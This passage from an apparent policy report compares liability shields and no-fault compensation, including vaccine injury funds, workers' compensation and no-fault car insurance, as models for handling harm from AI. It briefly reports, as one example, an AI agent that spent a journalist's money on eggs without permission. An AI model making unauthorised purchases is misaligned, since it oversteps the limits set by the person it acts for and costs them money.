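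Insurers have been more cautious. General business policies used to cover many losses involving AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates insurers' worry with a factory inspection system that, if badly calibrated, can pass an entire defective production run and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little past experience to help them price such a risk.

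In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" the technology. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. A builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it. Businesses could buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded hacking losses, but Rosanes found no comparable replacement for AI from state-approved insurers.

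These filings show what insurers may put in their policies, but not how many policies contain an exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cites a lawyer who said it was too early to know how widely insurers would use the exclusions. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That leaves businesses unsure whether they are covered.

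Industry leaders disagree about how serious this is. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The head of the insurer Chubb thought the industry could handle AI much as it had handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, takes the more worried view and proposes government measures to build up a market for AI insurance.

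AI adoption among contractors has grown while the insurance exclusions spread. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders in which 38 percent of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17 percent in 2025. There is no sign yet that the exclusions have stopped contractors from adopting AI, though they might have moved faster with full insurance, or might not have noticed the new wording.

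Doctors and other professionals have more reason to hesitate. A doctor who follows a mistaken AI recommendation may face a malpractice claim. Courts often judge professionals by what their colleagues customarily do, so it is safer to wait until a tool is common. But the same fear can make a doctor want a tool that catches errors. Evidence from state malpractice reforms suggests that, for medical devices, the fear of lawsuits encouraged adoption more than it discouraged it. The same may not be true of AI, whose errors can be harder for a doctor to foresee.

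A shield that covered only developers could make these users more reluctant to use AI, because more of the claims would fall on them, and a user whose insurance excluded AI would have to pay those claims itself. Shielding users as well would remove that fear, but Tsoy's model implies that it would also remove some of their reason to pay for safer AI.

### When delay costs lives

Delaying an AI system does harm if the system is safer than the practice it would replace. Suppose current practice injures 100 people a year and the AI would injure 60. Each year of delay then means 40 avoidable injuries. The developer might have to pay for the 60 injuries its system causes, but it gets no legal credit for the 40 it prevents. If most of the original 100 injuries went uncompensated, customers may not pay enough extra for the safer system to cover the developer's damages. The developer could then lose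 money on a product that would make people safer. Supporters of driverless cars often make similar arguments.

Courts may add to the problem by treating unfamiliar risks more harshly. Galasso and Luo describe an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Viscusi also cites a study in which Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding those in motor vehicles, across states from 1981 to 2000 and estimated that limits on tort liability led to 24,000 fewer deaths overall. Viscusi concludes that reducing liability costs improves safety. But comparing death rates between states does not show that safer products arrived sooner, and the states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways.

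The usual reply is that lawsuits also push makers to improve their products, as they seem to have done with medical devices. How much this matters depends on how long the delay would be and how much improvement the shield would prevent. Suppose liability would delay the AI system by two years but lead its developer to cut annual injuries to 30 before release. A shield that let the developer release the 60-injury version immediately would prevent 80 injuries during those two years. If the system then never improved, the shield would cause 30 extra injuries every year after that, cancelling the early gain less than five years after release.

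A rising safety standard could preserve the gain by requiring the shielded developer to cut injuries to 30 by the third year. The calculation also assumes that liability caused the whole two-year delay. If the developer was waiting for regulatory approval, or hospitals were not ready to use the system, the shield would not bring it into use any sooner, but injured people would still lose their claims.

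## What happened when vaccine makers were shielded and a fund paid the injured?

Since 1988, the United States has shielded the makers of routine vaccines from most injury lawsuits, and a public fund has paid people injured by those vaccines. Congress created this system after lawsuits threatened the supply of DTP, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough).

The DTP vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria. It often caused fever and sometimes seizures, and many parents blamed it for permanent brain damage, though researchers never firmly established that link. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), claimants filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its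 potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems led to shortages in 1984. Vaccine makers that stayed in business raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF.

A lasting shortage of the DTP vaccine could have been far deadlier than the vaccine itself. Whooping cough killed about 4,000 Americans a year before vaccination became common and about 12 a year afterward. A company that stopped making the vaccine would avoid further lawsuits over it and would owe nothing for the deaths a shortage caused.

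### How the American programme works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works. A tax of $0.75 on each dose of a covered vaccine goes into a trust fund. An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the maker. Government medical staff review the records, and one of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides the case.

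The special master starts from the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a listed injury appeared in time, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner must show a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. In either case, the petitioner doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless.

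Successful petitioners receive the cost of their care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is also $250,000. Congress set both $250,000 figures in the 1980s and has never adjusted them for inflation. The fund usually pays petitioners' lawyers, even in unsuccessful cases, if the petition was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis.

Petitioners who accept the result give up their claim against the maker. Those who reject it may sue, and so may those who withdraw because the special master has not decided within 240 days. The Act limits what they can sue for, but they can still claim that a batch was badly made or that the warnings were inadequate. A maker that followed federal requirements is generally protected against claims about warnings unless the claimant has clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud or other unlawful conduct.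 It also owes no punitive damages unless it committed fraud, wrongfully withheld information or otherwise broke the law.

The government told the Supreme Court that 99.8 percent of successful petitioners had accepted their awards, so lawsuits come almost entirely from people who lost in the programme or left it early.

### How much it has paid, and how slowly

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which helps run the programme, counted 30,096 petitions by August 1, 2026 (*Data & Statistics*, 2026). Almost exactly half of the 26,670 decided petitions led to compensation. The fund had paid about $5.0 billion to petitioners and $650 million in legal fees and costs.

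These awards are a poor measure of how often vaccines injure people. About 60 percent come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine was responsible. The success rate has also risen, by KFF's calculation, from 28 percent of petitions decided in fiscal years 2006 to 2015 to 77 percent in the next ten years. KFF suggests that part of the rise is due to a longer list of presumed injuries, to which the government added shoulder injuries from the injection itself in 2017. Even so, compensation is rare. For petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, the programme compensated 11,050 people, while makers distributed 5.65 billion doses. That is about two people per million doses, although HRSA reports one in its summary.

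The programme is much slower than Congress intended. A special master is supposed to decide a petition within 240 days, but decisions take two to three years on average. Annual petitions rose by 62 percent between 2015 and 2025, while the law still allows only eight special masters. More than 3,400 petitions were pending at the end of September 2025.

Delay also weakens the shield, because it lets petitioners withdraw their petitions and sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could go to court. The chief special master refused to pay that lawyer's fees in a case where the petition was plainly a formality. A compensation fund therefore needs enough staff to decide petitions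 promptly, which protects the makers as well as the injured.

### Bruesewitz and the duty to design a safer vaccine

The Act did not clearly settle whether someone could sue a maker for failing to design a safer vaccine. Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, when she was six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 in the next month. Her parents filed a petition in 1995 and lost. In 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

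The dispute concerned a clause that protects makers from liability for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, held that the clause bars every design claim. He reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would serve no purpose unless courts took the existing design as given. He also noted that the clause mentions manufacture and warnings but not design, the third standard ground for product liability. Finally, he doubted that makers would have returned to the market if Congress had taxed their vaccines but left them open to design claims, which are the hardest to predict.

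Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, read "unavoidable" as a condition that the maker had to prove in each case, so a maker would lose its protection if a safer design had been feasible. She warned that the majority had left "a regulatory vacuum" in which nobody made sure that vaccines kept up with science. A licence shows that a vaccine was good enough to sell, but its maker might still be able to improve it.

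Scalia replied that Congress had provided other ways to improve vaccines, including federal research, mandatory reporting of side effects and the FDA's power to revoke a licence. He considered it irrelevant whether these worked as well as lawsuits. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result. He thought design claims would let juries overrule experts in the cases where juries and experts were most likely to disagree, because most people who sued had already failed to persuade a special master.

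The trial judge had been more hopeful. He thought Congress had wanted "an umbrella under which manufacturers would improve the safety of their products" while remaining immune from design claims, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Supporters of a shield for AI developers hope for much the same thing.

### Did makers stop improving their vaccines?

The replacement of DTP suggests that they did not. Newer "acellular" vaccines contain a few purified parts of the pertussis bacterium and cause fewer reactions. Japan began using them in 1981. The FDA licensed Lederle's in 1991, but only for the later doses given to older children, and did not license one for infants until 1996. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the new type over the old in 1997, and Wyeth stopped making the old one the next year.

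So Lederle developed a safer vaccine while it had a good deal of legal protection, but this does not show that lawsuits were unnecessary. The many DTP suits of the 1980s had given makers a strong reason to look for an alternative, and the Supreme Court did not rule out design claims until 2011. Public money also paid for important trials, and the CDC's recommendation created a market for the new vaccine.

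But the acellular vaccine's protection fades sooner than that of the vaccine it replaced, and researchers think this contributed to later outbreaks of whooping cough. Scalia had observed that "the safest design is not always the best one". A jury considering one injured child could easily overlook the children whom a more effective vaccine would protect. A safety standard for AI could lead to the same mistake if it measured only the harm a system does, not the harm it prevents.

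Polio vaccination gives more support to Sotomayor. The oral vaccine contained live virus and paralysed a few Americans each year. An improved injected vaccine that could not cause polio had been available since 1987, but the CDC did not recommend it for every dose until 2000. Officials had reasons for waiting, since the oral vaccine was cheaper and could spread protection to people who had not received it.

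RotaShield, a vaccine against the stomach infection rotavirus, is a test of whether regulators can remove a dangerous product. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. Doctors then began reporting cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. The 1986 Act had required the government to establish this system (Rizek 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The CDC suspended its recommendation in July 1999, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at around one case per 10,000 infants, too rare for the original trials to detect reliably.

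The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each of them on more than 60,000 infants to look for this problem. This is probably the closest that vaccine regulation has come to a rising safety bar. The testing also took time, and the United States had no rotavirus vaccine for more than six years. During that period, the disease sent tens of thousands of American children to hospital each year.

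Sotomayor's warning was therefore too strong if it meant that only damages could make vaccines safer. But in each of these cases, much of the pressure on vaccine makers came from a public agency that tracked injuries and could shrink or close the market by changing its advice. No agency has comparable influence over the sale of AI systems. The cases also predate 2011, so they cannot show how makers behave when they know nobody can sue over a design.

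### Emergency vaccines and the British alternative

Congress gave vaccine makers much broader protection in emergencies. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can declare that a vaccine, drug or device is a countermeasure to a public health threat. The people and companies that make, distribute or administer it are then immune from "all claims for loss" arising from its use, including design claims. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The Act covers COVID-19 vaccines, and a separate Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program handles injury claims.

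The United Kingdom took a different approach after its own alarm over the pertussis vaccine. Under a 1979 Act, the government pays a fixed sum to people severely disabled by certain vaccines. It later lowered the threshold to 60 percent disablement, and in 2007 it set the sum at £120,000.

| | US routine programme | US emergency programme | UK payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against the maker | Allowed after a petition, but not over design | Barred, except for wilful misconduct | Allowed |
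| Who decides the claim | A special master, with appeal to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court | Government assessors, with appeal to a tribunal |
| What it pays | Care, lost earnings and limited pain and suffering | Medical costs, lost income and death benefits | One fixed sum |
| Who provides the money | Vaccine buyers and makers, through a tax on doses | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

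The emergency programme rarely pays. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 14,760 claims by June 1, 2026, most of them about COVID-19. Staff had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2 percent. Only 90 people had received money. KFF found that about three-quarters of the payments made by March were less than $10,000.

Much of the difference from the routine programme comes from procedure. Staff rejected 3,081 claims because medical records were missing and 2,673 because the claimant had missed the one-year deadline. Of the remaining claims for products the programme covers, about 8 percent succeeded. That is still low, partly because claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of direct causation. COVID-19 vaccines have no table of presumed injuries, and the programme does not pay for lawyers to help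 claimants assemble the evidence. Many claims may have had no merit, but these obstacles are bound to exclude some people with genuine injuries too.

Anyone designing a shield for AI could make the same mistake by enacting the immunity in detail and leaving compensation to a small office without dedicated funding. The British payment shows that compensation can be separated from immunity, because a severely injured person gets some money and keeps the right to sue. But the sum doesn't depend on how much care the person needs, and someone who is 50 percent disabled gets nothing.

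### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The American programme's future has become less certain since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the founder of an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in 2025. He accused the programme of corruption without giving evidence and promised to overhaul it. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves* quotes his complaint that special masters show "extreme bias" in the government's favour.

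In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. If the schedule took effect, Kennedy might try to remove some vaccines from the injury table, though it is unclear whether he can. If flu vaccine were removed, for example, people injured by it could no longer claim from the fund but could sue the maker directly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). The maker might still owe the tax, which only Congress can repeal. This would be a large change, since flu vaccine was the first vaccine named in 75 percent of the successful petitions filed from 2006 through 2024.

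Under other proposals, the fund would pay more people. Some of Kennedy's allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the table. Critics worry that adding common conditions without good evidence, especially autism, could bankrupt the fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. A special proceeding within the programme had already found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

For the emergency programme, the health department planned a table of injuries that it would presume COVID-19 vaccines and treatments had caused, according to AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups. By mid-July the department had not said which injuries the table would include. In October, US health secretary Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems reported after vaccination. Aboulenein (2026) reports that it includes a government clinic for patients and a proposal to pay doctors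 for reporting suspected injuries. Better reporting could reveal real risks, but payment may encourage reports of illnesses that vaccines did not cause.

Bills in Congress to appoint more special masters, raise the payment limits and move COVID-19 vaccines into the routine programme have not advanced. So an official can unsettle the system fairly quickly, but repairs have to wait for legislation. Similarly, if a shield for AI developers depended on an official's list, developers might not spend much to qualify for protection that the next administration could withdraw.

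### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

To be protected, vaccine makers need a licence and must follow it when they manufacture and label the vaccine. They do not have to reach a safety score that rises over time. The FDA examines safety and effectiveness before it grants the licence, but it has never published detailed criteria for that judgment. A maker can keep its shield for decades with an old design. The DTP vaccine that Hannah Bruesewitz received, for example, was first approved in 1948.

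A licensed vaccine is also nearly the same in every dose, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to change how it is made. Because of this consistency, researchers can combine reports from millions of patients and detect a risk as small as RotaShield's, and a short table of injuries and time limits can settle many claims. AI models change far more often than vaccines do, and a single model can give medical advice to one person and write software for another. A table might work for a narrow product, such as a system that reads one kind of scan, but it is hard to imagine one that covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

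The vaccine tax gives makers little reason to be careful because it has never used experience rating, which would tie each company's payments to its own record of harm. Congress originally taxed riskier types of vaccine more, charging $4.56 a dose for DTP and $0.29 for oral polio vaccine, for example. It replaced those rates with a flat rate in 1997. Under the original rates, two companies that sold the same type of vaccine still paid the same tax per dose, even if one company's version injured more people.

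A fund of this size could not cover an AI disaster either. Vaccine injuries are rare and mostly unconnected, so the programme's costs are predictable and have totalled less than $6 billion in nearly four decades. Insurers fear that one AI fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. A fund financed by a small charge on each use might then run out of money before paying them all.

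## Do other no-fault schemes make people less careful?

Governments use no-fault compensation for car crashes, injuries at work and harm from medical treatment, as well as for vaccine injuries. Researchers have studied for decades whether people take less care when they no longer face lawsuits.

Compensating people without proof of fault does not in itself weaken the incentive to be careful. If a no-fault scheme charges an employer the full cost of every accident, the employer has at least as much reason to prevent accidents as under negligence law. The incentive weakens if somebody else pays, or if careful and careless companies pay the same rate, as they do under the vaccine tax.

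| Scheme | Who pays | Does the payer's own record affect the price? | Can the injured person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand accident compensation | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | For some employers, but not for doctors or product makers | Not for compensation |
| Nordic patient insurance | Health care providers, mostly public | Hardly at all for the individual doctor | Yes, but few do |
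| North American workers' compensation | Employers | Usually, and more for large employers | Generally not the employer |
| No-fault car insurance in some US states | Drivers, through their own insurance | Partly, through premiums | Only above a threshold of cost or severity |
| Florida's birth injury fund | Doctors and hospitals | No | Rarely, once the fund accepts the injury |
| Britain's rule for self-driving cars | The car's insurer, which can then recover from whoever was responsible | Yes, through premiums and recovery claims | Yes |

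### Schemes that cover a whole country

New Zealand has gone furthest in replacing lawsuits. Since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has paid for treatment and up to 80 percent of lost earnings after almost any accidental injury. Injured people cannot sue for compensation, although courts can still award exemplary damages to punish outrageous conduct. The scheme spends little on deciding who was at fault. *The Road from Medical Injury to Claims Resolution* (Sloan, Whetten-Goldstein and colleagues, 1997) cites an estimate that overheads were 10 percent of its spending.

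Since 2011 the corporation has based some employers' levies on their own claims. But a hospital pays no levy for the patients it injures, and neither does a manufacturer whose product injures customers. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would also pay no levy for the harm it causes, unless the legislature added one.

It is hard to tell whether New Zealanders became less careful, because the law changed for everyone at once. One study found that no-fault laws increased road deaths in Australia and New Zealand. But New Zealand had also cut its speed limit during the oil crisis, a few months before its scheme began, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

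Sweden began insuring patients against treatment injuries in 1975, and the other Nordic countries followed. The usual test is whether an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury, so patients don't have to show that their own doctor was careless. They can still sue, but few do, because the insurance pays similar sums. Separate authorities deal with incompetent doctors, which makes it easier for a doctor to admit that something went wrong, and doctors often help their patients claim. There is no good evidence that Nordic doctors take less care than they would under the threat of lawsuits, but here too a moderate effect would be hard to detect without a comparison group.

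### Do drivers take less care?

American car insurance offers a better test, because only some states adopted no-fault laws. In a no-fault state, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. They can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough or costs more than a set amount. By 1975, 16 states had adopted such a system.

In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) compared fatal accident rates in all US states from 1968 to 1994 and found significantly higher rates under no-fault. They tried to account for the possibility that states chose no-fault because of conditions that also affected accidents. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that limits on drivers' liability increased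 traffic deaths by about 6 percent.

Other researchers disagree. Cohen and Dehejia recount that in 1982 Elisabeth Landes found more deaths under no-fault, but in 1986 Zador and Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two further studies, published in 1985 and 2001, found no significant effect. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, Loughran's 2001 report for the research organisation RAND, also found no significant effect.

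The disagreement may arise partly because states that limited lawsuits generally made insurance compulsory at the same time. Insurance can make drivers less careful even when the right to sue is unchanged. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects by also studying states that made insurance compulsory without adopting no-fault. They found that deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, also links higher minimum levels of compulsory cover to more road deaths.

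No-fault insurance probably made American drivers slightly less careful, though the effect is uncertain. That researchers found any effect on deaths is perhaps surprising, since a driver who killed someone could usually still be sued. Drivers also have a strong reason to be careful whatever the insurance law, because they can die in a crash themselves. An AI developer is rarely among the people its system injures, so removing its liability could reduce care by more than these studies suggest.

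Sloan and colleagues think the effect of no-fault insurance on how carefully people drive depends largely on whether premiums reflect the driver's own record. Many European countries require insurers to use a "bonus-malus" system, which gives discounts for years without claims and charges more after an accident. Drivers there still have a financial reason to avoid crashes, regardless of who pays the victim.

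### What experience rating does to injuries

Most of the evidence on experience rating, which ties premiums to past claims, comes from workers' compensation. Employees injured at work receive medical care and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault, and generally give up the right to sue their employer. Insurers and public boards use experience rating for many employers. Small employers have too few accidents for their records to be a reliable guide to their risk, so their premiums depend mostly on their industry.

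A systematic review, *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence, based on seven studies, that stronger experience rating goes with fewer and less severe injuries. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* tested the idea less directly, with data from 25 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1979. Generous benefits can increase recorded injuries, because workers may take less care or report more injuries. But they also give experience-rated employers more reason to prevent injuries, because each one costs them more. As expected, the link between benefits and injuries was weaker in larger firms, though the evidence was less strong on a second measure of injuries.

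More recently, WCIRB (2023), the body that calculates experience ratings in California, examined employers whose rating had worsened enough to turn a discount into a surcharge. Their claims then fell more than those of other experience-rated employers, and the relative fall was largest, at 8 percent, among medium-sized employers. Some of this may be chance, since employers often do better after a few unusually bad years even if they change nothing.

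Fewer claims may also mean that employers are hiding injuries. When British Columbia introduced modest experience rating in 1986, claims fell for injuries that needed only medical care and for those that caused a short absence. Safer work could explain this, but these are also the injuries that employers can most easily persuade workers not to report.

In a 2012 presentation on experience rating, Mansfield said that economists often do not try to distinguish the two explanations. Mansfield also said that employers facing higher premiums challenge claims, which brings back the arguments about blame that no-fault compensation was meant to end. In Ontario, a 2012 report by the law professor Harry Arthurs called experience rating a "moral crisis". According to Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a study the next year concluded that employers were suppressing claims, but it could not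 establish how many. The group, which campaigns against experience rating, also blames it for encouraging companies to give dangerous jobs to temporary workers, whose injuries then count against the temp agency.

The details of the scheme seem to matter. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* summarises a comparison in which Ontario's version reduced claims more, but the reductions under British Columbia's lasted longer. An AI developer whose levy rose with each reported injury would have the same temptation to contest or hide claims, and would usually hold the logs needed to prove those claims. Experience rating for AI would therefore need an independent source of injury reports.

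### Florida's flat fees

Florida created a fund for birth injuries in 1988 without experience rating. Malpractice premiums for obstetricians were rising steeply, and the legislature hoped to reduce them by taking the most expensive cases out of court. The fund covers babies above a minimum weight who suffer permanent and substantial mental and physical impairment from oxygen deprivation or mechanical injury around the time of birth. If an administrative judge accepts the claim, the fund pays for the child's lifelong care. The family then cannot sue unless there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, malice or wilful disregard for safety.

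An obstetrician who wants this protection pays $5,000 a year, no matter how many babies are injured in their care. Hospitals pay $50 for most births, and other doctors pay $250 a year whether or not they deliver babies. These fees give nobody a reason to be more careful. But Sloan and colleagues thought the fund was unlikely to have affected care in its early years, because it covered so few injuries and many families could still sue. Courts let families sue, for instance, if nobody had told them before the birth that their doctor belonged to the scheme.

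Lawsuits may not have been improving deliveries much, in which case the fund had little deterrence to remove. *Effects of the threat of medical malpractice litigation and other factors* examined births in Florida in 1987, before the fund opened, and found no systematic improvement in outcomes where the threat of litigation was greater.

Families in the scheme get money quickly. NICA's *Report of the Florida Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Association* (2025) puts the average time to pay or refuse an expense at 2.36 days. But few families qualify. In the year to June 2025, judges accepted 24 claims and denied 47, mostly because the injury had not happened around the time of birth or was not severe enough.

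The larger problem is that the fund collects too little money. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that the fees have not changed in nearly 40 years, although medical costs have risen and the injured live longer. Doctors and hospitals paid about $38 million in 2025, while the fund incurred $143 million in claims. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by $189 million. In 2023 it came within $2 million of having to refuse new claims, which would have sent families back to court and exposed doctors to the lawsuits they had paid to avoid. The legislature responded in 2026 with a bill that lets the fund hold smaller reserves and makes a halt less likely, but does not change the basic fees.

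### Who pays when a car drives itself?

Britain kept liability but changed who pays first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act also lets the insurer limit what it pays to a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

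This arrangement leaves the difficult technical argument to the insurer, which can afford experts and may have seen many similar crashes. The manufacturer still has a reason to make the car safer if insurers pursue it. They must prove their case under ordinary law, so they may not bother when the loss is small or the manufacturer withholds its data. Insurers could still charge more for car models that crash often. Too few self-driving cars have used British roads since the rule took effect in 2021 to show whether these pressures work.

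In 2019 the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", a fund paid for by the makers of highly automated vehicles that would compensate everyone injured in the operation of those vehicles. The fund would replace lawsuits over those injuries once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles. Manufacturers would then pay for crashes that no court would call their fault, including some they could prevent with better software. To reward safer companies, the fund would need to base each company's payments on its past claims, which is called experience rating. That would be fairly easy, because the make of a crashed vehicle is known.

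### No-fault funds proposed for AI

In 2025 and 2026, several writers suggested similar arrangements for AI. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes starting with pilot schemes for narrow uses, such as financial agents that spend money without permission. One of its examples is an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs. A fund could settle such a claim using the payment record and the user's instructions.

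Besides moral hazard, Haykel warns that a voluntary fund could lose its safest members. Suppose one developer's system causes $10 million in harm a year and another's causes $50 million. If the fund charges each $30 million, the safer developer will want to leave, and the other's contribution must then rise to $50 million. Compulsory membership or experience rating would avoid this. Haykel also suggests copying the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then seek the money from the polluter, much as a British car insurer can seek it from a manufacturer. Haykel further suggests giving developers immunity only if they pass an outside audit and join a compensation scheme.

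In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran argues for a government-backed fund to cover harm from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision while regulators relax some rules. Tran says that a government that designs the experiment shares responsibility for the result, and that small companies may be unable to pay. The fund would supplement the companies' liability, not abolish it. Tran thinks other penalties can preserve deterrence even if companies pay less compensation, but notes that sandboxes often suspend fines. If a fund also relieved companies of damages while fines were suspended, they would have little financial reason to be careful.

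Private insurance could serve some of the same purposes as a no-fault scheme. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes that insurers pay people harmed by agreed categories of error in AI legal advice. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts a role for insurance but warns of moral hazard unless liability also depends on checks of how the system behaved, including whether it stayed within its limits.

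### What AI lacks

The older schemes depend on injuries that an administrator can recognise. Florida's fund can check a baby's weight and medical records, but still rejects most claims. AI can cause injury, financial loss, reputational damage or job loss, and not all have an obvious price. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that this variety also makes it harder for insurers to sort risks into groups. There are also few past payments to learn from. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in only 65 recorded AI incidents, about 6 percent of those it examined.

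No-fault schemes also need injuries with a fairly clear cause, because claimants don't have to prove carelessness but still have to show what caused the injury. A workplace accident usually has a time, a place and witnesses. If a patient delays treatment after a chatbot's reassurance and then gets worse, the disease may have progressed even with prompt treatment. Paying every such claim would be expensive, and requiring firm proof would bring back much of the difficulty of a lawsuit.

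Finally, the administrator has to know whom to charge and how much. Governments already register cars, employers and doctors. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, a point the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, emphasises in a model bill that would make those companies strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A levy on them would be easy to collect, but it would miss many businesses that adapt or run freely downloadable models. It would also need some measure of how much risk each company creates. Car insurers can use miles driven and workers' compensation boards can use payroll, but the amount of text a model produces is a poor guide to danger, because a short answer that gives the wrong drug dose can do more harm than a long poem.

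## What happens when meeting a regulator's standard is a defence in court?

Under a regulatory compliance defence, injured people can still sue, but a company can defeat or weaken the lawsuit by showing that it obeyed the regulator. No-fault schemes instead pay injured people without a lawsuit.

Under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, complying with regulations is seldom a complete defence. American courts generally treat a product that breaks a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. In negligence cases, many states treat the violation itself as carelessness unless the defendant has a good excuse. But obeying every regulation is only useful evidence for a company, and the jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more.

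The rule is lopsided because most regulations set minimums. A company that misses the minimum has probably been careless, while one that reaches it may have done no more than the law demanded. The regulation may also be out of date, or the industry may have helped write it. In 1969, for example, a four-year-old girl in Minnesota suffered severe burns when her pyjamas caught fire at a kitchen stove. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, which Congress adopted in 1953 from a standard the textile industry had helped develop. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court still upheld $1 million in punitive damages against the fabric's maker.

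The Texas presumption that protected Honda is an exception made by a state. The strongest American exceptions come from federal preemption.

### When federal approval blocks state lawsuits

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's diseased artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure, but the doctor had inflated it to ten. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

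The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its fullest review, in 1994. Federal law forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that this clause barred the Riegels' claims. A verdict against the approved design would in effect have required Medtronic to make a different one.

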